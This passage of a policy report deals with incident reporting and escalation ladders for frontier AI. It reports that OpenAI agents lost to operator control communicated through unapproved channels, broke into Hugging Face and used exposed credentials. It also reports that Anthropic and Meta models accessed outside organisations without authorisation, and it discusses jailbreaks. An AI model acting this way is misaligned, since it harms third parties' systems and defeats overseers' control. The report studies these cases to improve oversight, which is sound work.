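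There is no similarly clear record for the United States. OpenAI's July 21 statement does not name any public authority that the company had notified. Neither does the technical report's chapter on the initial response, which mentions Hugging Face, the software supplier, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI may have briefed agencies privately, but it is unclear whether or when it notified a federal agency or California's Office of Emergency Services. In June, news of a jailbreak with no confirmed victim had reached the US cabinet in about a day.

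### Did the law require a report?

California law probably did not require a report of the break-in. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover it, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53.

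Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so OpenAI's only likely duty to report would have come from the category for models that deceive their developer. The agents communicated through channels OpenAI had not approved, but getting around a restriction is not necessarily deception. If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report was due by August 4.

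In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). It may have learned from the incident, or it may have expected tougher rules anyway and wanted to influence them. Either way, legislators now have less reason to fear that the largest developers will oppose every wider definition.

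The EU's duty to report serious incidents already existed in July, although the AI Office could not yet enforce it. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty applied, partly because of its definition of harm and partly because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. This does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how the exemption works when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

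Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the case outside the reporting rules, but Herbosch considers it reportable. OpenAI's choice of models complicates the question. An internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part with reduced safeguards. A developer whose unreleased model acted alone would have a stronger argument for not reporting an equally serious intrusion.

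The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside a laboratory, since a duty to report every failed test would discourage testing. But once a model reaches someone else's computers, the victim is in the same position whether or not the model was for sale. The Commission could issue guidance that the exemption ends when a model affects an outside system, or legislators could write that limit into law.

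### The incidents OpenAI did not report

Two smaller cases show how much a harm threshold can leave out. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. People had edited the site about 20 times in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. According to Euractiv, OpenAI had not reported it to the AI Office either.

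A week later, other independent researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

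OpenAI's decisions may have been lawful. A flood of posts on an abandoned wiki does not look like serious harm to property, and the facts about RubyGems are disputed. But the RubyGems incident happened about two months before the Hugging Face break-in, and it also involved agents reaching outside services during OpenAI's work. An authority would have learned more from an early notice about RubyGems than from a full account of the later damage.

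There were also more such episodes than the public cases suggest. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's office states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure probably includes both trivial and serious episodes. Fully investigating all of them would be a heavy burden for the developer and the government, but short notices, perhaps sent in monthly batches, would be manageable. Officials could look for patterns in the notices and ask for details about a few episodes.

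### Anthropic and Meta

By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed a similar incident. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission official's remark on July 31 suggests that Anthropic told the EU before it told the public. But coverage of the EU inquiry does not make clear when Anthropic discovered the access, when it warned the three organisations, or whether it notified an American authority. Without this information, outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic acted faster than OpenAI.

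The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed to the State Department in October raise the same difficulty. The first dated from May, about five months earlier. If Anthropic discovered that application only in the autumn, the company could still have met a deadline that ran from discovery. A ladder would also need to measure the time from an event to its discovery. Otherwise, a company that monitors its agents poorly could have a perfect record of reporting on time.

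Meta had a similar case during cybersecurity testing by an outside company, Irregular. According to Meta's explanation, reported by SHOOTonline, a "misconfiguration" gave the model internet access, and the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta promised a report after its investigation. A contractor running a test may learn of an escape before the developer does. The two would have to agree whether the reporting deadline runs from when the contractor or the developer learns of it, and which of them notifies the authorities.

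### When a blog post serves as the report

Much of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from company blogs. Public posts have advantages. Hugging Face's announcement prompted OpenAI to get in touch, and OpenAI's first post warned defenders before it had finished investigating. OpenAI's later updates to the post were also useful. On July 28 it added that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, and that the "pre-release" model it had mentioned was a research prototype it never intended to release.

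But a company decides what goes into its own post. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page report from Hugging Face in late July, alongside seven bullet points from OpenAI. OpenAI published its detailed account of the missed signals on August 26, which was 36 days after its first announcement. A regulator's form would have included the date of discovery from the start, even if it was provisional.

Officials in Europe and California found the information the companies volunteered insufficient. After reviewing it, the EU AI Office sent both OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, as Bot Mutiny recounts. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had to ask for this information after the event because there was no agreed list of what the companies should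 send.

*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. Bonta sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also objected that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found.

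OpenAI has published more about this break-in than most companies publish about theirs, and the Attorney General's allegations are still unproven. OpenAI's account of this incident is good, but it does not answer a regulator's question about the other 80.

The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on July 19, followed by an exchange in which the two companies matched their evidence. A dated notice sent to an authority on July 19 or 20 would have made this disagreement easier to settle.

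### SB 53's first year

The California suit relies on older and more general laws. The complaint's title page cites the state's rules on unfair competition and public nuisance, and Smalley reports that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state can collect SB 53's much larger penalties for a missing report only if the law required that report.

The law has a working intake system. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers can confidentially submit critical safety incidents and their summaries of risk from internal use. Members of the public can also use it, so the researchers who found the wiki posts could have sent their evidence to the state without going through OpenAI. It is unclear whether the office would have treated it as a critical safety incident.

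The number of reports the portal has received is not publicly known. The first annual summary is due to the governor and the legislature in January 2027. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether no incidents occurred, developers failed to report them, or the definition excluded them, as it did the one at Hugging Face. The office could reduce this doubt by also publishing the number of submissions that fell outside the definition and the typical delays from event to discovery and from discovery to report.

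In their November study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is still changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. The researchers expect incidents to become more frequent and serious. They recommend that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they say that how incoming reports are sorted is one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks, so weaknesses in California's design can spread.

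The events of 2026 support that recommendation, but they also suggest that better sorting will not be enough. An office can only sort the reports it receives, and in the OpenAI cases independent researchers and an Attorney General with subpoenas did much of the checking. California would have to widen the definition of an incident before its reporting system could do that checking.

Several contributors to the study have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a listed author, became Anthropic's Chief Global Affairs Officer, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the study before moving. Michael Chen, another author, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, where he may have to deal with the problems the study describes.

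## What do the ladders used in nuclear safety, public health and cyber defence teach?

California's reporting system for AI incidents is in its first year, but other fields have had escalation ladders for much longer. American nuclear plants have used four emergency classes since about 1980, countries have reported outbreaks under the current International Health Regulations since 2007, and US agencies have rated cyber incidents on a common scale since 2016. In all three fields, writing a scale has been easier than getting people to report promptly.

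### Four emergency classes for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each nuclear plant's emergency plan and the plans for the surrounding area to include a standard set of emergency classes, so that the control room and the county use the same terms. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines four classes for power plants.

| Class | What has happened | What the declaration sets off |
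|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be getting worse, or there may be a security threat | Staff prepare to respond |
| Alert | Safety has become substantially worse, or could; any release should be far below federal limits | Emergency staff stand ready, and outside authorities get current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Major failures of the systems that protect the public have happened or are likely | Monitoring teams go out, and the people needed for an evacuation report to their posts |
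| General Emergency | Substantial core damage has happened or soon will, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Protective measures planned in advance begin |

A county official who hears "Site Area Emergency" knows what to do without having to understand the fault in the reactor.

The NRC gives plant staff 15 minutes to declare a class, starting, as in the dam example, from the first instrument readings that indicate an event. Staff then have another 15 minutes to notify the state and county. They must notify the NRC straight afterwards, and within an hour of declaring the class. They notify the county before the NRC because the county may have to move people.

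Plants must also report many non-emergency events within one, four or eight hours, under the federal rule published as eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. The eight-hour group includes any condition that could have stopped an important safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time. The AI reporting laws set no such deadline for a failed safeguard that nobody has exploited.

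Two smaller provisions would also suit AI. A plant that plans a news release about a safety event must notify the NRC within four hours of the event, so the regulator shouldn't have to rely on the company's public statements. During an event, the plant must also immediately report any plant behaviour its staff don't understand. That rule would have covered the agents' unexplained communication at OpenAI in early July.

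No American nuclear plant has declared a General Emergency, the top class, since regulators set the criteria after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so only exercises have tested that class, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's own association.

### Why Fukushima's rating kept changing

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), by contrast, rates events from 0 to 7 to show the public how serious they were. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced it in 1990. According to the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, American plants don't have to use it to classify events or notify anyone.

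The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant shows why the two jobs need separate scales. On March 12, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the plant, Japanese authorities rated the accident at level 4, "Accident with Local Consequences". The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) records that rating alongside the evacuation of an estimated 170,000 people from within 20 kilometres. The government had not based the evacuation on the rating. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013), the government ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave on the first evening, after emergency cooling had failed, then extended the zone to 10 kilometres, and to 20 after an explosion.

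On March 18 the authorities raised the rating to level 5 for each of three reactors. On April 12 they treated the three as one event and rated it at level 7, the highest level. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes the change to new data on the radiation released, not to a change at the plant. In fact, the IAEA reported early signs of recovery on the same day. But the new number led people to ask whether the accident was getting worse, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*

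They also asked whether Fukushima was as dangerous as Chernobyl, the only other accident rated level 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). *INES Rating on the Events* (2011), from METI, the Japanese ministry that included the nuclear regulator, estimated Fukushima's release at 3.7 × 10^17 becquerels, a unit of radioactivity. Chernobyl's was 5.2 × 10^18, about 14 times as much, but the two accidents share a rating because INES has no higher level.

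IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) reconstructs what officials could have known in the first days of the accident. The loss of cooling justified a rating of at least level 3. The state of the reactor cores could have justified a rating as high as level 5, and the size of the release one as high as level 7. An official who needed an accurate rating before ordering an evacuation would have had to wait weeks.

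The IAEA therefore advises against using INES to decide on an emergency response. It also warns that when operators and regulators use the scale to reach agreement, operators may face pressure to rate events too low, and regulators to rate them too high. The pressure to underrate grows if companies treat the ratings as a measure of their performance.

CJS, Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, has the same difficulty as INES, because comparing a jailbreak with other tools takes time. In June, Anthropic's full comparison came 18 days after the order. A first response has to rely on facts that people can establish within hours, such as whether a second team has reproduced the technique and whether it is public. The CJS score could follow. Until then, the developer could report a minimum, such as "at least CJS-1", which would be more honest than a precise score that may change twice in a week.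 The IAEA recommends reporting a minimum for accidents that are still developing.

### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. Each one must maintain an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any time, and must assess unusual health events on its territory. PAHO's *Risk assessment*, from WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists four questions:

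1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must report four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, whatever the answers. The 24 hours start only after the assessment, so a country that assesses slowly also reports late.

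A country with too little information to answer the questions should still consult WHO. The 2024 amendments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), changed this from "may" to "should". WHO can also act on reports from other sources, but it must first ask the country concerned to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to give an initial reply. A similar rule would have helped in June 2026, because officials who heard about the jailbreak from Amazon would have had to put the evidence to Anthropic before acting and give it a day to respond.

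For the most serious events, WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected country and taking advice from a committee of experts. If the country and the Director-General can't agree within 48 hours, the case still goes to the committee, so the country has no veto. The declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Under this simple step-down rule, someone has to make the case for keeping the measures, whereas Anthropic had to make the case for ending those in the June order on Fable 5.

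In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested how well the four questions work. They asked national offices in 142 countries to judge ten invented events and compared the answers with an expert panel's. Typically 82% of the offices agreed with the panel on events it considered notifiable, but only about half agreed on the others. Sixty-four percent of the offices also broke the rule at least once by ignoring their own answers to the questions.

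That result is tolerable for an early warning system, since the offices caught most of the serious events, though they would have sent WHO some unnecessary reports. But Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that, in practice, the same offices were not yet a major source of early information. Since they could recognise a notifiable event in a test, the cause was probably something else, perhaps slow detection or a reluctance to report.

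### Would a middle alarm help?

WHO's expert committee on COVID-19 first met on January 22, 2020, and its members disagreed about whether to declare an emergency. According to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?*, the Director-General waited until January 30 to declare one, although an independent panel later concluded that WHO could have done so at the first meeting. WHO had no alert level below an emergency, so the divided committee could not recommend a lesser alarm. According to Pavone's *The COVID-19 Pandemic, the Failure of the Binary PHEIC Declaration System* (2022), the proposals for reform all aim to encourage earlier reports and responses.

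Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues argue in *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)* that a middle alert level would make things worse. They expect political pressure to keep outbreaks at amber, where governments would get used to them. The five-colour US terrorism alert stayed at yellow for its last five years, and the public grew cynical about it. In Somalia in 2011, a five-phase hunger scale did not prevent long inaction before the crisis reached the famine level.

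The countries that amended the Regulations in 2024 considered a middle level, called an "early action alert", but rejected it and added a top level instead. This level, a "pandemic emergency", is an international emergency that, among other conditions, is overwhelming health systems in several countries or is at high risk of doing so. The new level took effect in September 2025, although eleven countries, including the United States, have rejected the amendments. It may help mobilise governments late in a crisis, but it would not have helped the committee in January 2020.

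Wenham and colleagues' examples are a good argument against tiers that don't oblige anyone to act, but a weaker one against tiers in general. An Alert at a nuclear plant, for example, is a middle level with specific duties. WHO also can't force a country to follow its recommendations, whereas a national government can bind the companies it regulates. A ladder between a developer and its own government could therefore have useful middle tiers. One between governments would face more of the problems that Wenham and colleagues describe.

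### The US scale for cyber incidents

In 2016 the US government adopted a common schema for rating cyber incidents, alongside a presidential directive on responding to them.

| Level | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| 5, Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or people's lives |
| 4, Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public safety, national or economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
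| 3, High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on these |
| 2, Medium | May have an impact on these |
| 1, Low | Unlikely to have an impact on these |
| 0, Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

Agencies treat an incident at level 3 or above as significant and normally form a joint group to coordinate the response. The agencies choose the level, rather than the company that was attacked. CISA also scores incidents on factors such as how far intruders got into a network and how hard it will be to recover. Both factors would make sense for scoring an incident in which an AI agent escaped its operators' control.

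The schema is less useful for findings that come before an attack, because it rates the effects of an incident, and a jailbreak that only testers have used has had no effects. The words that separate the levels are also vague. Two agencies could easily disagree about whether an impact is "demonstrable" or "significant", though they have a shared list of what to consider.

The federal duty to report cyber incidents has been much slower to take effect. A law of March 2022 requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24, but the duty starts only when CISA issues a detailed rule. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), the final version was due in autumn 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025)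 gave a new date of May 2026. A lapse in government funding then delayed public meetings on the rule until June, and Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a further postponement. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), Covington was still advising companies in September on how to prepare, and expected the rule that month at the earliest.

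Four and a half years after Congress passed the law, nobody yet had to file a report under it. CISA had reason to take care, because the rule covers many companies in 16 sectors. But an AI law that left its triggers to a later rule could miss several generations of models. Congress could reduce that risk by writing a simple duty into the law itself, to apply until the detailed rule is ready.

### Why people keep quiet, and what changes their minds

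Victims of cyberattacks often don't report them. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a group that extorted money by locking up its victims' data. This let the FBI compare Hive's victims with the reports police had received. FBI director Christopher Wray said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement.

Countries have more to lose from reporting outbreaks. Wenham and colleagues describe governments pressing WHO not to declare an emergency on their territory, and they connect the late declaration for Ebola in West Africa with fears of economic disruption. Countries can be punished for reporting promptly. In November 2021, South Africa quickly told WHO about the omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. AI developers could draw a similar conclusion from June 2026, when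 a worldwide shutdown came about a day after a report about one jailbreak.

Aviation has done more than most fields to protect people who report safety problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding about its approach, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

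The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power over them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

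After a 2001 Danish law protected aviation staff who reported their mistakes, reports to the national air traffic control company rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

In the United States, the natural recipient for reports of AI near misses is CAISI, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order. A developer might be more open with an office that cannot restrict its models, though that office would have to pass on anything above an agreed severity. The aviation bargain would need changes because it protects individual pilots and controllers, while an AI developer is a company with lawyers and investors. A broad amnesty could also excuse carelessness. It would be safer to protect employees who report in good faith, and to limit the company's protection to near misses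 that it reports on time and then fixes.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear engineers can set thresholds for accidents that have never happened because they know what heat does to fuel without cooling. Nobody can calculate in the same way how much damage will follow from a model's score on a hacking test. AI also has few serious accidents to learn from, but it does have near misses, and short reports of these would help officials set thresholds. Developers and agencies could also repeat Haustein and colleagues' experiment with ten invented AI findings. This would cost little and quickly show which definitions people interpret differently.

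A nuclear emergency also has a location, so planners can draw a zone around the plant, and the authorities inside it know they need to prepare. A jailbreak of a public model may affect people anywhere with an internet connection, so no local authority is the obvious one to notify first. For stolen weights and escaped agents, the boundary of the developer's computers could partly replace the plant fence, since crossing it is a fairly clear event.

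The emergency measures differ too. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, but a developer can switch off a hosted model almost at once. That makes AI emergencies easier to stop if nobody has copied the weights, but it also tempts officials to start with the most drastic measure, as they did in June.

The changing baseline is probably the hardest difference to deal with. A water level that endangered a reactor 30 years ago still endangers it today, whereas a jailbreak can become harmless within months as other tools catch up. The health regulations partly solve this by combining a short fixed list, which includes smallpox, with general questions. An AI ladder could have a similar list that includes stolen weights. For everything else, it could use questions about whether the finding might cause serious harm, whether it was unexpected, whether it could affect other developers'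 models and whether outsiders could easily find it. These questions should stay useful for longer than any particular test score.

For the June jailbreak, the two sides would have disagreed about the first question, and the answer to the second was probably no. But the answer to the last two was yes, since the request was simple and other models could answer it too. Those two answers would have required a quick notice, even without agreement on how severe the jailbreak was. The rule would also catch many trivial jailbreaks, since simple tricks often work on several models. It would be practical only if a notice took a few minutes to write and did not by itself allow the government to restrict the model.

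## What should each tier oblige the two sides to do?

If a notice alone does not let the government restrict a model, an escalation ladder must specify what does and how severe the restriction may be. In June 2026, US officials went from telephone requests to a worldwide licence requirement within a day, although there are many intermediate measures.

### From watching a model to halting training

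*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the ways a developer can limit a model after release, from blocking a single user to destroying the model. CNAS gives a shorter list for jailbreaks: patch the jailbreak, correct the safeguards more broadly, require verified identity, or cut off public access. The table combines the two lists, adds a halt to training, and ranks the measures roughly by how burdensome they are.

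| Measure | What the developer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Searches its logs for the technique and blocks accounts that misuse it | Staff time |
| Patch | Trains the safeguards against this particular technique | A few days' work |
| Tighten classifiers | Blocks a wider range of requests | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Limit a feature | Caps prompts per hour, shortens the tasks an agent can do alone, or removes its access to other software | Lost work for customers who need the feature |
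| Require verified identity | Lets only checked users reach the dangerous functions | Delay, loss of privacy, and exclusion of people who can't prove who they are |
| Suspend access | Withdraws the model from all or nearly all users | Everyone's work with the model |
| Halt training | Stops work on the next model | Part of the developer's lead over competitors |

The ranking is approximate. Suspending a model for a day may cost users less than six months of a classifier that refuses harmless requests.

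O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to choose a combination of measures that fits the threat. Filtering the model's answers suits dangerous biological designs, while a cap on prompts suits misuse that depends on volume, such as spreading disinformation. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users build agents that can run continuously. Journalists discover such agents trying to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and informs the authorities. Several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other controls, it lifts the limit again.

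The company in this case could act quickly because it already had a list of approved customers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need preset thresholds for such measures, along with continuous logging and monitoring. Identity checks need the most preparation. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in June, and in its July account of Fable 5's safeguards it said it expects to block professional hacking tests until it can better limit them to "known good actors". A tier that calls for verified access can't work if the developer has no way to verify users, so the agreement should require the developer to build and test a verification system beforehand.

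Governments have work to do as well. If a jailbreak lets more people carry out cyberattacks, CNAS suggests that the government help to harden the systems attackers are likely to target. This takes longer than switching off a model, but it doesn't deprive anyone of the model, and it still helps if the attackers move to another one. Even if the report turns out to be wrong, a hospital still benefits from a better-protected network. Defensive work should therefore start at a lower tier than suspension. There is less to patch against biological weapons, but officials could ask DNA synthesis companies to check their orders more closely.

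The government should also have a deadline for checking the developer's finding. Without one, a temporary restriction could last as long as officials took to arrange a test.

### What developers have promised and what they have done

In its June 30 statement, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify "appropriate government counterparts" and give them its new safeguards to test. A new team would watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

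Requiring "confirmation" weakens the promise, because Anthropic did not say how long it could take to confirm the severity, and its own example is a jailbreak that is already causing devastating harm. A ladder could keep the promise but set a time limit for confirmation and require measures that impose little burden in the meantime.

Anthropic has gone further than this without any order. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. It had also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights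 (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Amodei had already called for slower AI development in September.

O'Brien and colleagues worried that a company that restricts its own model would lose money and fall behind less careful competitors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, so investors seem to have approved in this case. That is thin evidence, since a planned delay is very different from withdrawing a product that customers already use. Anthropic also chose the standard its next model must meet, and will presumably judge for itself when the model has met it.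 A halt under a ladder would need a condition that outsiders could check.

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, another developer accepted a partial measure at the government's request. According to Mayer Brown, on June 26 the developer released new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" and called this a short-term step towards wider access. Officials and developers could therefore agree on something between full release and none.

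### What the EU can order, and how fast

The EU AI Office has the broadest set of explicit powers over models. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this as a power to require action, although the article uses the word "request".

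Before it can request risk reduction, the office must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to consult the AI Board before an evaluation. The office can then appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as for breaking its other duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), issued in July 2026, extends this access to model weights where appropriate and allows the Commission to have the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch the tests.

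If a developer offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer binding and close the case. A developer could offer the responses set out in a ladder this way, which would make them enforceable without a new law. Reporting deadlines might not qualify, because the provision covers only measures that reduce a risk.

Developers have procedural rights too. *Article 94*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives them the protections in an older European Union product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to challenge it, and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before acting. In urgent cases, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

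The July rules, which took effect on August 10 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, add a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs to find only that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a *prima facie* finding). When the Commission seeks a fine, by contrast, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

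This route requires an apparent breach of the law, not just danger, so a developer that had followed every rule could contest the order even if its model had a severe jailbreak. The provision also sets no end date for interim measures. The duty to review urgent decisions promptly helps, but less than an expiry date would.

The AI Office may also struggle to use its powers quickly. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and says qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a recommendation from the policy organisation Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people for this work by 2030. Some older models are not yet fully covered because, according to Wilson Sonsini, developers generally have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

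### What American officials can order

The US Commerce Department can act much faster, with fewer safeguards. In June it used an "is informed" letter. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

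Companies have few ordinary ways to contest an export control order. The export control statute exempts the department's work under it from most of federal administrative procedure law, including the sections on public comment and court review. The customer who sued over the June order therefore had to argue on other grounds, such as that the department had exceeded its statutory powers. According to Harvard Law Review, sanctions law would have been an even weaker basis for the order, partly because that law protects the exchange of "informational materials".

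Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that private, one-off directives leave the industry and the public ignorant of the threat. It suggests that the department publish its concern, what a company must do to resolve it, and whether other models are likely to have the same problem. Mayer Brown suggests a public control category with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Either proposal would supply part of a ladder under existing law, if the courts uphold the department's claim to authority over access to models.

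A few days before the June order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. As Rozenshtein recounts, he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, announces a pending bill that shows how an appeal could work. The bill would let the government order that dangerous AI systems be slowed down or shut down. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the government five days to answer, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. A ladder could adopt both deadlines even if the bill fails.

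### When to act before anyone is sure

A restriction is proportionate if it prevents more harm than it causes, but officials often have to decide before they know whether a report is right. A small calculation can help, though the numbers here are all invented.

Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak that will take three days to check, and there is a 10% chance that the report is right. If it is right, misuse will cause $50 million of harm a day. Suspending the model would prevent all of this but cost users and the developer $20 million a day. A partial measure, such as allowing cyber requests only from verified users, would cost $1 million a day and prevent 80% of the harm. The expected costs over the three days are:

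- **Wait:** 3 × 0.10 × $50 million = $15 million.
- **Partial measure:** 3 × ($1 million + 0.10 × 0.20 × $50 million) = $6 million.
- **Suspend:** 3 × $20 million = $60 million.

The partial measure is best in this case. The answer changes with the harm at stake:

| Harm per day if the report is right | Wait | Partial measure | Suspend | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.5 million | $3.3 million | $60 million | Wait |
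| $50 million | $15 million | $6 million | $60 million | Partial measure |
| $5 billion | $1.5 billion | $303 million | $60 million | Suspend |

With these figures, waiting is cheapest if the possible harm is below $12.5 million a day, and suspension is cheapest if it is above $950 million a day. The partial measure is cheapest across the wide range in between, which is a good reason to have several partial measures ready.

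The length of the check doesn't affect the ranking in this simple version, because it multiplies all three costs equally. It does matter if suspension also has a one-off cost, for example because it breaks software that customers have built on the model. Suppose that cost is $30 million, the possible harm is $250 million a day, and no partial measure is available. Waiting then costs $25 million a day, while suspension costs $20 million a day plus the $30 million. Waiting is cheaper for a three-day check ($75 million against $90 million), but suspension is cheaper for a ten-day check ($230 million against $250 million). A government with slow testers therefore has reason to suspend models more often.

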